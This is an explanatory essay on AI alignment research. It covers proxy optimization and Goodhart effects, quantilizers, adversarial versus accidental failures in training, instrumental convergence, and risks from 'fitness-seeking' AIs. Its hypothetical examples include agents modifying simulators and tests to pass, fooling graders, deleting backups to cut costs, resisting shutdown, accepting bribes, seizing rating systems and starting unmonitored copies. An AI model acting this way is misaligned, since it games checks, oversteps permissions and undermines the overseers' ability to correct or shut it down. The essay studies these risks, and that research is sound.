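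It can be hard to see in advance how maximizing a harmless-sounding score would cause harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. The agent is scored on the number of power outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so a capable agent loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The number of outages falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent that acted at random would probably not get a change to the code accepted.

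### Goods that compete for the same resources

Score and harm are linked whenever the things a proxy leaves out use resources that could improve the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people want more of each of several features of the world. Limited resources prevent all the features from being high at once, and each feature has a lowest possible value. The proxy includes only some of the features.

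Their first theorem is that if the system's optimization settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. To prove this, suppose a missing feature were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. That would raise its score, so it had not finished optimizing.

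Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that ranks content for users. The system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four features. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

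Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and no feature can fall below 0. True utility starts at 18. As the system moves resources into revenue and engagement, true utility can rise to 20, when all four features equal 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and diversity and well-being reach 0. The proxy rises throughout, from 6 to about 14. In the paper's calculations, true utility eventually fell below its starting level for every pair of features the designers might have put in the proxy.

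The storage agent's savings follow the same curve. Suppose each copy costs $100 a day, the data are worth $10 million, and each copy still has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each day.

| Copies kept | Daily bill (the proxy) | Expected daily loss of data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $300 | $0.01 | $300 |
| 2 | $200 | $10 | $210 |
| 1 | $100 | $10,000 | $10,100 |
| 0 | $0 | $10 million, at once | $10 million |

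Deleting one copy is an improvement. Deleting a second takes the same $100 off the bill but makes the expected total almost 50 times as large. The cost-cutting agent described at the beginning stopped when one copy was left, but an agent that minimized only the bill would delete that one too, because it costs as much as the others did.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. The first, compactness, loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one feature the proxy omits can fall low enough.

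### Is that condition the right one?

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a world can satisfy it even when maximizing the proxy does no harm. His example has two features, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. True utility is highest when x and y are both about 3.32. A system that maximizes x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0.

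If the world started with 3 of each, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, but people end up better off in the second because y cannot fall any further.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Neth finds this implausible, since maximizing a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the company's table, for example, the worst outcome is a loss of $10 million, so compactness fails, but the agent still ruins the company's archive.

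He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in the best possible states, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum. If it holds, maximizing the proxy never gives the best result, though it might still improve on the present. Actual Balance requires that some missing feature is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. If Actual Balance holds, fully maximizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

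Actual Balance gives the company something it can check. Suppose a rule prevents the agent from deleting the last copy of any data, so the minimum is one copy. If the data are worth $10 million, keeping one copy is far worse than keeping three, so the agent will do harm despite the rule. If the data are worth only $10,000, the expected daily loss with one copy is $10 and the total daily cost is $110, compared with $300 today. The agent is then right to delete two copies, even though this reaches the extreme state.

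These theorems describe the state that optimization eventually reaches, but not how quickly it gets there. An agent that stops early, or cannot control the missing features, may never do the damage. Both papers consider ways to prevent it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the system can safely maximize the proxy if it holds every missing feature constant. They also show that people can keep benefiting if they regularly replace the proxy with one that covers whatever currently matters most. This requires a system that doesn't waste resources, lets people change its goal, and alters the world slowly enough for them to keep up.

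Neth objects that if people could measure every feature well enough to do this, they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a more modest policy of stopping as soon as things get worse, but adds that the damage may appear late. This policy is hard to apply to the storage agent, because after the agent deletes the second copy, everything the company can see has improved, and the remaining copy will last almost three years on average.

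### Proxies with large errors

The storage bill accurately records what the company pays, but many proxies also contain errors. Developers often train language models with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, hoping that the reward model is accurate for familiar answers.

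Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied when this works in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The result depends on how often very large errors occur. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a light-tailed one, such as a bell curve, where they become rare very quickly.

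Suppose the storage agent estimates how much each plan would save. True savings follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in thousands of dollars. For one plan in a million, regardless of its merits, a glitch in the billing software adds 100 to the estimate. (A single error of fixed size is not strictly heavy-tailed, but it has the same effect here.)

Suppose the agent picks any plan with an estimate above 3. About 1,350 plans in a million really save that much and only one has the glitch, so the average true saving is about 3.3. If the agent accepts only estimates above 6, about one plan in a billion really saves that much, while a thousand in a billion have the glitch. The average true saving then drops to about 0.006, almost the same as for a plan picked at random.

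Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens in general when errors are heavy-tailed, independent of true value and sufficiently more extreme than the true values. As the required score rises, the average true value returns to that of unselected options. The penalty for unusual behaviour does not reliably prevent this. A model could answer normally but once in a million times give an answer that the reward model wrongly scores at 10 million. This raises its average reward by 10, but its behaviour hardly differs from the original model's, so the penalty is tiny.

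"Catastrophic" here means that all the benefit of optimizing disappears, which is much milder than a catastrophic state. The glitched plans are no more likely than other plans to destroy the data. An agent that picks one wastes the company's effort, but the chance of losing the data stays at the base rate, ε.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, stronger optimization keeps helping. When errors and true values follow bell curves of the same width, half of any gain in the proxy is real, so a plan estimated to save 6 actually saves 3 on average. Independence matters as much as light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average out to zero at every level of true value, but occur only among mediocre options. Selecting hard for the proxy then picks a mediocre option whose score was raised by error.

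The researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. They scored thousands of random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one of the tests on random strings was ambiguous. This suggests the errors were light-tailed too, but the researchers couldn't measure the errors directly or search every possible text.

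Kwa and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which the true quality of a model's answers started to fall as it got better at scoring highly. This over-optimization should not occur if errors in real reward models are also independent of true value. They think error and value are probably linked, because answers that earn undeserved points may have features that people dislike. Neth gives the example of chatbots that learn to flatter and deceive users because users reward it. When error and value are linked, true value can drop below the unselected average, and a high score for the agent again goes with harm.

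The 2024 tests covered small models, so they are weak evidence about the reward signals that developers use now. Some signals, such as a trading agent's profits, are naturally heavy-tailed because financial returns include rare but enormous gains and losses. Developers could cap the reward, but a ruinous loss would then be penalized no more than a large one.

### Picking at random from the good options

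Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit the damage without knowing whether score and harm are linked. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those human experts would take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common each one was in the original range.

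This is the same procedure as in the formula ε × h / q. Since h is at most 1, the risk is at most ε/q. With q at 0.01 and ε at 10^-9, the probability of a catastrophe is at most 10^-7, or one in ten million, even if the proxy puts every catastrophic action at the top of the ranking. By contrast, an optimizer that compared a billion candidates and ranked catastrophic actions highest would pick a catastrophic action 63% of the time.

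*Embedded Agency* compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it. A person who takes an apple at random is very likely safe, even without inspecting any of them.

A quantilizer gets weaker results than a maximizer. If the proxy scores follow a bell curve, an action from the top 1% scores about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on average, while the best of a billion actions scores about 6. The risk of catastrophe also accumulates. Over a million actions, it is about 0.1% if the system acts like the experts it copies, but up to 9.5% if it is a quantilizer with q at 0.01.

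The guarantee depends on how safe the starting distribution of actions is. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a distribution that people can trust would come from. For the storage agent, the obvious source is the commands that the company's engineers have used to cut costs. If one in a billion of those commands destroyed all the data, the agent would be very safe. But suppose the engineers routinely deleted backups they knew were obsolete, and one in 200 of their commands would be disastrous if copied without that knowledge. The guarantee would then only limit the agent's risk to 50%.

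The risk also depends on whether the agent ranks whole sequences of commands or individual commands. Suppose that destroying the data takes three deletion commands, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being the engineers' next command, so the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 1 billion. An agent that ranks whole sequences and picks from the top 1% can raise this to 1 in 10 million at most. If it instead ranks each command separately and picks from the top 1% each time, it can raise the chance of each deletion to 1 in 10, and the chance of destroying the data to 1 in 1,000.

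### How complete would a proxy have to be?

Instead of limiting the search, developers could try to improve the proxy until maximizing it is safe. Two recent papers suggest that this would be difficult.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small mistake can be enough if the proxy rewards a means as well as the end it serves. In the paper's main example, an agent that reaches the real goal earns a large reward, M, and then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If it stays at an intermediate step instead, it can earn an average of M/20 per step. When the wait after the goal is longer than about 20 steps, staying earns more, so the agent never goes on to the goal. The company could make this mistake by giving its storage agent a small daily reward for free disk space. Free space is useful only because new data will need it, but the agent would earn the most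 by keeping the disks empty.

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about people's wishes a proxy must contain. They consider fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes, and compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that competently maximizes an arbitrary objective will rearrange the world to suit that objective, probably with terrible results. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance of these two robots.

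They prove that an agent that maximizes its proxy perfectly can stay above the threshold only if the proxy contains at least K/p bits of information about people's wishes. K grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome. Each outcome has an average probability that the agent could bring it about, taken over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these averages. The bound divides by p because the agent may not be able to achieve a given safe outcome in every environment, so the proxy has to identify alternatives. If each safe outcome is achievable in only one environment in a million, the proxy has to identify something like a million of them.

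Suppose true value runs from 0 to 1 in practice, the safety threshold is 0.5, and maximizing an arbitrary objective gives a benchmark value of 0.01. Then K is about 2.3 bits, and if p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which developers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

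The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. This is plainly false of what people actually want, since anyone who learns that a company would hate to lose its invoices can guess that it would hate to lose its contracts too. The paper extends the result to groups of similar outcomes that share one value, and argues that the number of groups a proxy must cover could still be huge. But the extended result still assumes that knowing the value of one group doesn't help predict the value of the others. The theorem is therefore strong evidence about agents that cannot generalize from one kind of harm to another, but weaker evidence about agents that can.

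Marklund and colleagues also find that moderate optimization can be better than none or a great deal. Under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the harmless starting point if the agent stays close enough to its original behaviour. Maier and Maier use existing mathematical results to argue for great caution about optimizing too far in general-purpose AI.

Maximizing a harmless goal is still likely to end less badly than maximizing a hostile one. Marklund and colleagues note that an agent maximizing the exact opposite of what its designer wanted would typically do much worse than one maximizing an arbitrary objective. The cost-cutting agent has no reason to corrupt the company's invoices or publish its customers' passwords unless this lowers the bill, while a hostile agent might do both. But if either agent deletes the last copy of the company's data, the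 loss is the same.

### Would real systems maximize in this way?

The theorems apply to systems that maximize a fixed proxy. Rohin Shah doubts that developers will build such systems. He argues that a system with a simple, explicit goal would keep breaking common-sense rules and prove useless long before it reached human-level intelligence. A useful system has to understand those rules, so he expects it to behave more as if it were uncertain what people want. Extreme states are good for only a few possible goals, so a system that considers many goals will usually avoid those states. It may also learn people's caution from their conventions.

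In the storage example, deleting the second copy saves $100 a day but adds $9,990 to the expected daily loss. An agent that thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that the company cares about the data will therefore keep the copy, even if it is almost sure that the company wants only a low bill.

This works only if the agent considers the right possibility and has a rough idea of how much is at stake. If neither the agent nor its developers thought of something people value, uncertainty about other goals won't protect it. Shah thinks the most important constraints are easy to learn, since it isn't hard to work out that humans don't want to die. Marklund and colleagues' proof assumes instead that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. On this point, Shah's view seems much closer to how current language models learn. But an agent can know what people want without acting on it.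 It could predict that the company would be furious about losing the backups and delete them anyway, because its training rewarded only lowering the bill.

Shah also hopes that AI systems will first fail in unexpected but less than catastrophic ways, so that developers can learn what to look for. This assumes that early failures are visible and that later ones resemble them. Garrabrant and others at MIRI want a design that remains safe even if it optimizes much harder than its developers intended. Shah agrees that this would be better, but thinks it would take a lot more time and effort, which developers may not have.

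Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, accepts much of the argument about extreme states but rejects the design it assumes. Many proposals combine an actor, which suggests plans, with a grader, which scores them. If the actor's only goal is a high score, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and Turner expects a sufficiently intelligent actor to succeed. He thinks a cleverer grader won't solve this and that developers should avoid building an agent with that goal.

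He illustrates the difference with two children. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and the other wants to work hard. While they are young, they behave alike. As they get cleverer, the first child learns to exploit what sways his mother's judgement, while the second keeps working hard. The second child still compares plans and picks ones he thinks are good, but has no use for a plan that merely looks good. Similarly, an agent that wants the company's data to survive has no reason to trick the software that checks the backups.

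Turner also points out that errors of judgement aren't always disastrous in an ordinary search. Someone who compares three research projects while in a bad mood may pick the wrong one, but the mistake is unlikely to be fatal. The danger comes from searching an enormous range of plans for the one with the highest score, which people don't do and AI systems may not need to do.

Turner's argument is about how a finished agent makes decisions, and he explicitly sets aside the use of a grader in training. But training is also a search, and it reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high score, including behaviour that fools the grader. His reply therefore assumes that developers can use an imperfect grader to produce an agent that pursues the intended goal itself. If the checking software accepts corrupted backups often enough during training, the storage agent may learn to aim to pass the check.

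## How could an AI come to work against its principals?

Training can give an AI system an aim that its principals would reject, but that does not mean the training process is itself working against them. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes between these two ideas in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) and admits that he had confused them until just before writing it.

A misaligned AI optimizes against people. Shlegeris expects that even if ten clever reviewers checked its proposals for hidden dangers, it would come up with something harmful that all ten missed.

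The chance that training produces a harmful model depends on how common such models are among those it might produce, because gradient descent, which adjusts the network during training, doesn't search for harmful ones. If half of the models it might find were safe, the developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Dangerous models that training could have produced but didn't are never run, so they do no harm. Once a harmful model is running, however, the danger depends on whether it has even one open route to harm.

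### Closing half the routes

Suppose each training run has a 1% chance of producing a storage agent that would try to destroy the company's data. The company could halve the risk by improving its training until the chance is 0.5%. Or it could leave the training as it is and close half of the routes by which such an agent could destroy the data.

Closing half the routes an AI agent could use to deliberately cause harm may barely reduce the risk. Suppose there are 20 routes, including a delete command, a faulty software update and a stolen administrator password. Each has an independent 50% chance of working, and the agent can tell which ones do. It needs only one, so it fails about once in a million times with all 20 open and about once in a thousand with ten open. If there is a 1% chance that the agent tries to cause harm, closing ten routes lowers the overall risk from almost exactly 1%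 to 0.999%.

| Routes open | Overall risk if each route has a 50% chance of working | Overall risk if each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000% | 0.88% |
| 10 | 0.999% | 0.65% |
| 5 | 0.97% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a mistyped command is equally likely to hit any of the 20 routes, closing ten of them halves the risk, because a random error can't switch to another route. The opposed agent can switch, so the company gains most against it by closing the last few routes or by making every route much less likely to work.

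*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* describes a prison where the inmates do maintenance work. If the guards start watching one office, the inmates will work better there, but anyone planning to dig a tunnel from that office will dig it from the next one instead.

### How low must the failure rate be?

In the comments on that essay, Rohin Shah argued that developers should try to prevent a powerful adversarial optimizer from arising, and should rely on defending against one only as a last resort. While they are still trying to prevent it, no such optimizer is working against them, so the danger is a chance failure in training. Developers need a very low rate of failure because such a failure could create an adversarial optimizer.

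The more models developers train, the lower the chance of producing a model opposed to its principals must be in each run. If that chance is 1% and the runs are independent, 100 runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one such model. At 0.01% per run, the chance is about 1%. The runs may not be independent, since one flaw in the data or the scoring could affect them all. A company may also run thousands of copies of a single model, and every copy would start with the same aim.

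The risk of a deliberate catastrophe falls in proportion to how rare it is for models to oppose their principals, as long as training does not select for such models. The rarity of catastrophic actions offers much less protection, because an opposed model can search for them. If 1% of models are opposed and 90% of those succeed, the risk is 0.9%. If one model in a million is opposed, the risk is below one in a million, however good that model is at finding catastrophic actions.

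Shah's view assumes that AI capabilities grow gradually. He wrote that if he came to expect a sudden jump, his beliefs would change radically and he would be much less optimistic.

Nobody knows how often training would produce an AI that works against its principals. A system that wanted influence would have a reason to do well in training, since that is a way to get influence. Training would therefore keep such a system if it produced one, though Paul Christiano writes that he does not know how often that would happen. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training has more ways to reach a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals than one that reliably shares them. Shlegeris points out that this is a claim about the proportion of bad models among those training can find, and that most of them might be bad even if nothing selects for bad ones.

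### Does training have an enemy?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objects to treating training as a problem in computer security. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time stays effective, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat it. The hostile AI that might result the other 1% of the time also can't interfere with training before it exists.

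Pope accepts that opponents appear later, such as users who try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. He doesn't think an AI has to withstand every possible trick to count as having good values. Torture or starvation could make any person act badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations, and an AI could similarly avoid inputs that would corrupt it.

The essay *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* takes the opposite view, arguing that a capable learner will find out which of its developers' safety assumptions are false. In one of its examples, developers reward an AI programmer for performance and penalize vulnerabilities in its code. At some point, the AI writes a program with a vulnerability that the developers can't detect. They give the AI the highest possible reward, which reinforces the habit of writing undetectable vulnerabilities.

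This example only partly supports the reply. Training favours code with a hidden vulnerability only if it earns more reward than clean code, perhaps because careless code is quicker to write. Training can therefore steadily reinforce behaviour that exploits a flaw in the scoring, as it does with any faulty proxy, without reinforcing an aim of harming the developers.

The pressure also depends on the training method. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, considers methods in which a helper AI trains or checks the main one. It rates the main system's incentive to exploit the helper as high when the main system learns from a reward model and low when it learns by imitating examples. These ratings are subjective, but the reasoning is plausible. For example, a storage agent gains by fooling the software that checks the backups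 if that software determines its reward, but not if the agent learns by copying engineers' commands.

Developers can even create an opponent by the way they use a test. Suppose 1% of training runs produce an opposed model and an inspection tool catches 90% of those. If the company discards every flagged model and starts a new run, the chance that it keeps an opposed model falls to about 0.1%. This fits Pope's picture, since a new run has learned nothing about the tool. If the company instead uses the tool's verdict as a training signal, the training may only hide the hostile aim from the tool, as Christiano warned, and the 90% figure no longer applies.

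### The non-adversarial principle

Pope and Eliezer Yudkowsky agree that developers should avoid creating a hostile intelligence in the first place, but Pope thinks this is much easier than Yudkowsky does.

Yudkowsky's version of the rule, in the entry *Non-adversarial principle* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, is that an AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with the people who operate it. If the AI has an off-switch, the designers should first think about how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then about how to guard it. The entry compares an AI that looks for ways out of its container to a toaster with one part that heats the bread and a tiny refrigerator that cools it again.

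Developers should still build containment. A nuclear power plant has a concrete shell in case the core melts, even though its operators don't expect that to happen. In the storage example, the company should restrict the agent's permissions and also be very surprised if the agent ever tests them. If it relies on the permissions alone, it is betting that it has thought of every route the agent might find.

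In the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said Yudkowsky thinks most of the difficulty lies in never producing a powerful adversary. People often take Yudkowsky to mean that developers will face such an adversary and must learn to beat it. An AI that can search widely enough to be useful may also find strange and extreme plans, so Bensinger describes the task as balancing "on a knife's edge between disaster and irrelevance". Shah replied that he already understood everyone to be aiming to avoid powerful adversarial optimization.

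Bensinger also quoted Yudkowsky's test for any design, which is to ask what the AI would do if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome. If the result would be terrible, the design has a bug, even if the AI is currently far too weak to cause it. Yudkowsky compares this to a space probe that would crash if all the other planets lined up, a fault engineers should fix without first working out how likely that is.

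The cost-cutting storage agent fails this test because, with unlimited power, it would delete everything to reduce the bill to zero. The test is strict, though, because an agent could fail it over an aim it would never have the means to pursue. The test identifies designs that rely on the AI's weakness for safety, but it does not measure how much harm they will do.

According to Arbital, nobody knows how to carry out the principle in full. If designers make the AI want to have a shutdown button, it may still never want anyone to press it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want to press it, it has a reason to influence what people want. If they make it shut down once somebody presses the button, it may first build another agent to finish the job. Each fix blocks one way around shutdown, but an AI that is good at finding ways to complete its task will move on to another.

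### Instrumental convergence

The trouble with the shutdown button comes from a general tendency called instrumental convergence. Agents with very different goals may pursue the same means, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping options open, because these help with a wide range of goals. The storage agent, for example, can't lower next month's bill if the company shuts it down today, so it could come to work against the company without bearing it any ill will.

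In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this idea for simplified environments, where an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives a fixed reward. The list of rewards represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

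A state's power is roughly the average reward per step, across many possible goals, that an optimal agent could earn starting from that state. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down stays in one state forever, so it earns 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one earns 2/3 on average, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, the average is 9/10.

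The theorems also cover goals that aren't chosen at random. For example, a goal might give a reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state produces a goal that favours staying on. If an agent cares only about the long run and can end up shut down or in any of nine other final states, shutdown is the best choice for only one of the ten possible positions of the reward of 1. In general, Turner and colleagues show that if one action leads to all the kinds of options that another does, and perhaps more, then at least as many rearrangements of any goal's rewards favour the first action as favour the second. This is what they mean when they write that "most" goals make it optimal to keep options open.

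The proof applies only to agents that choose optimally in environments with this kind of symmetry, which many environments with a shutdown state have. The paper leaves extending the result to trained agents for future work. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that such theorems make fairly specific assumptions about the decisions an agent faces and about its goals, which have to take the form of rewards that add up over time.

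*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a later result about an agent that has learned some goal compatible with its training, rather than an optimal agent. This is closer to real systems but still an idealization. The paper also notes that Turner himself has warned against drawing conclusions about trained systems from optimal ones, since he thinks reward is not what trained systems optimize. In 2024 he withdrew his endorsement of an earlier essay about the theorems because its speculation seemed wrong to him, though its technical explanations were correct.

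### How much power would an AI want?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for a catastrophe requires a much stronger claim than the theorems support. An agent may not seek power even if power would help it reach its goals, and an agent that seeks some power may not seek enough to take control from humanity permanently. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

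In his most inventive objection, Thorstad changes the environment. He supposes that the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as states in which it counts sheep. He calls this network Dreamland. If it is large enough, it offers more options than staying at work does, so the theorem now implies that most goals favour going there. If real agents would do this, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is just shutdown under another name, then counting options is also a poor way to predict whether an agent would resist shutdown.

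Thorstad also notes that an agent acts on its own goal, regardless of what most rearrangements of that goal would favour. If we know that an agent wants to be shut down, we learn little about its behaviour from the fact that most similar-looking goals would make it want to stay on.

These objections weaken the theorems as evidence about how often training will produce opposed models. Training does not shuffle rewards at random, so the fraction of rearrangements that favour power is not the probability that a trained system will seek it. The objections do much less to weaken the argument about a particular agent with a known aim. If the storage agent's only aim is to lower the bill, a shutdown would prevent future savings, so it has a reason to resist, whatever other goals would imply.

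Thorstad doubts that capable systems will have such narrow aims. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is evidence that the model understands what people want, but a system trained for a long time to maximise a score could give the same answer and still pursue the score.

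How much power an agent could gain also affects whether it will pursue it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face, so knowing that power is useful is not enough to predict what an agent will do. But it argues that power's usefulness is more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could stop anyone from ever interfering with it again would have fewer reasons to hold back than one that could only gain a little more storage.

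### AIs that only want a good score

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Alex Mallen (2026) calls an AI a fitness-seeker if it wants to score well in training or evaluation, or wants developers to deploy it, and has no larger plan. A storage agent of this kind would care only about its rating for today's clean-up. Mallen contrasts fitness-seekers with classic schemers, which share one long-term goal across all their copies and need control of the world's resources to achieve it.

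Mallen gives three reasons why fitness-seekers are safer. First, they lack ambition, so people can often satisfy them easily. If an agent wants only a top rating, the company can give it one. Second, each copy cares only about its own score, so it would readily report another copy's misconduct for a reward. Third, their misbehaviour is easy to notice at first, because an agent that cares only about today's rating cannot wait years for a better moment to cheat and has little reason to fear being found out next week.

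These advantages are smallest for an AI that wants developers to keep using it. It has to hide anything that might make them replace it, including misbehaviour by other copies of itself. Developers would also have to give up more to satisfy it, because it wants to do the most important work itself.

Mallen nevertheless describes several ways fitness-seekers could cause a catastrophe. They could do important safety work badly, develop different aims, come under outside influence, or try to take control directly.

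#### Instability

A fitness-seeker's aims may change after deployment. A very ambitious task could lead one copy to adopt a larger goal. A copy that has hidden one mistake may need to hide more and more to keep the first from being discovered. A copy that seeks a high score may find that nobody is scoring it any longer and have to work out what to pursue instead. Mallen thinks such reflection could go in unpredictable directions.

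The change might need to happen only once, which becomes likely over millions of tasks even if the chance in each is one in a million. The changed copy could then pass its goal on through shared memory files, message channels or code. Mallen expects ambitious long-term goals to spread better than short-term ones, because a copy with a long-term goal gains by recruiting others, while one aiming for a good score today has little reason to influence other copies' future goals. He cites the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X as a milder example of a trait spreading between copies.

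Shah's argument applies here too, but in deployment instead of training. A rare, accidental change creates an optimizer with a larger aim, and that optimizer then works to make the change common. Tests before deployment could not rule this out, even if the agent was completely honest in all of them.

#### Manipulation

An agent is easy to bribe if its goals are easy to satisfy. If the storage agent wants only a high rating, an intruder, whether a person or an AI, could promise it one in exchange for the administrator password. Mallen suggests that a single ambitious copy could win over many selfish ones by promising to reward them after a takeover. They might well believe the promise if the takeover looked likely to succeed, since the winner would give up almost nothing by keeping it.

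Mallen also considers a stranger possibility, in which nobody contacts the agent. Whoever ends up in power could later reward the AI systems that helped them, so an agent that cares about distant rewards might help the side it expects to win. He calls this plausible but quite uncertain.

Bribery removes much of the protection that the copies' selfishness provides, because they can act together without sharing a goal if someone can bribe each of them separately.

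#### Outcome enforcement

A sufficiently capable fitness-seeker might take control just to secure its score. Suppose an agent cares only about the probability of getting a top rating, and the company gives it one 99% of the time if it cooperates. A weak agent might have a 10% chance of seizing the rating system and would lose everything if it failed, so it cooperates. A much stronger agent that would succeed 99.9% of the time does better by seizing the system, even though the company was already giving it nearly everything it wanted.

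The agent's calculation changes if it also cares about the harm it would do, or about limits on how it gets its rating. But having a goal that is easy to satisfy offers no protection if the agent compares only probabilities. The agent would also have to prevent people from reversing the result, which could mean taking control of much more than the rating system.

Developers could make an AI more likely to work against its principals by reacting badly to early warnings. If they notice an agent cheating and train it until they see no more cheating, they may end up with an agent that cheats more carefully. Over many rounds, this kind of training favours AI systems that think further ahead, such as those that behave well because they want developers to keep using them.

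An agent might also start copies of itself that nobody monitors, perhaps only to look around. Mallen thinks this could lead to something worse, because the copies have already undermined the developers' control and can expect people to find out eventually unless someone prevents it. The copies can also think at length, without supervision, about what to do next.

Mallen calls the analysis speculative. He doubts that wanting a high score on a single task would directly motivate an AI to take over the world. He finds that motive more plausible in an AI that cares about its score over the long term and doesn't trust people to keep providing it. He also doubts that an AI capable of taking over would still be a fitness-seeker, since competition between goals and reflection on them might already have replaced its limited aim with a more ambitious one.

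## What kinds of failure did AI systems show in 2025 and 2026?

Mallen's account of fitness-seekers is mostly prediction, but by the summer of 2026 researchers also had real failures to examine. Some looked like scatter, where a system does something different each time and serves no goal. In others, the system looked like it was pursuing a proxy or opposing its principals. Two especially informative sources are a study of how consistently language models make mistakes and an investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

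### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal at all. The research came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The researchers gave a model the same task many times and compared the results. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much the individual results differ from that average. Together they make up the total error:

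error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its results vary but their average is almost right.

Error-incoherence is simplest to calculate in the coding experiments. A unit test checks whether one part of a program works, and the model's code either passes (1) or fails (0). If the code passes in a fraction p of the runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so for a single test it equals p, the pass rate.

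| Runs passed out of 30 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A model that always fails is therefore perfectly coherent by this measure, while one that fails only three times in 30 is 90% incoherent. Over many tests, the measure is roughly the average pass rate, weighted towards the tests the model fails most often.

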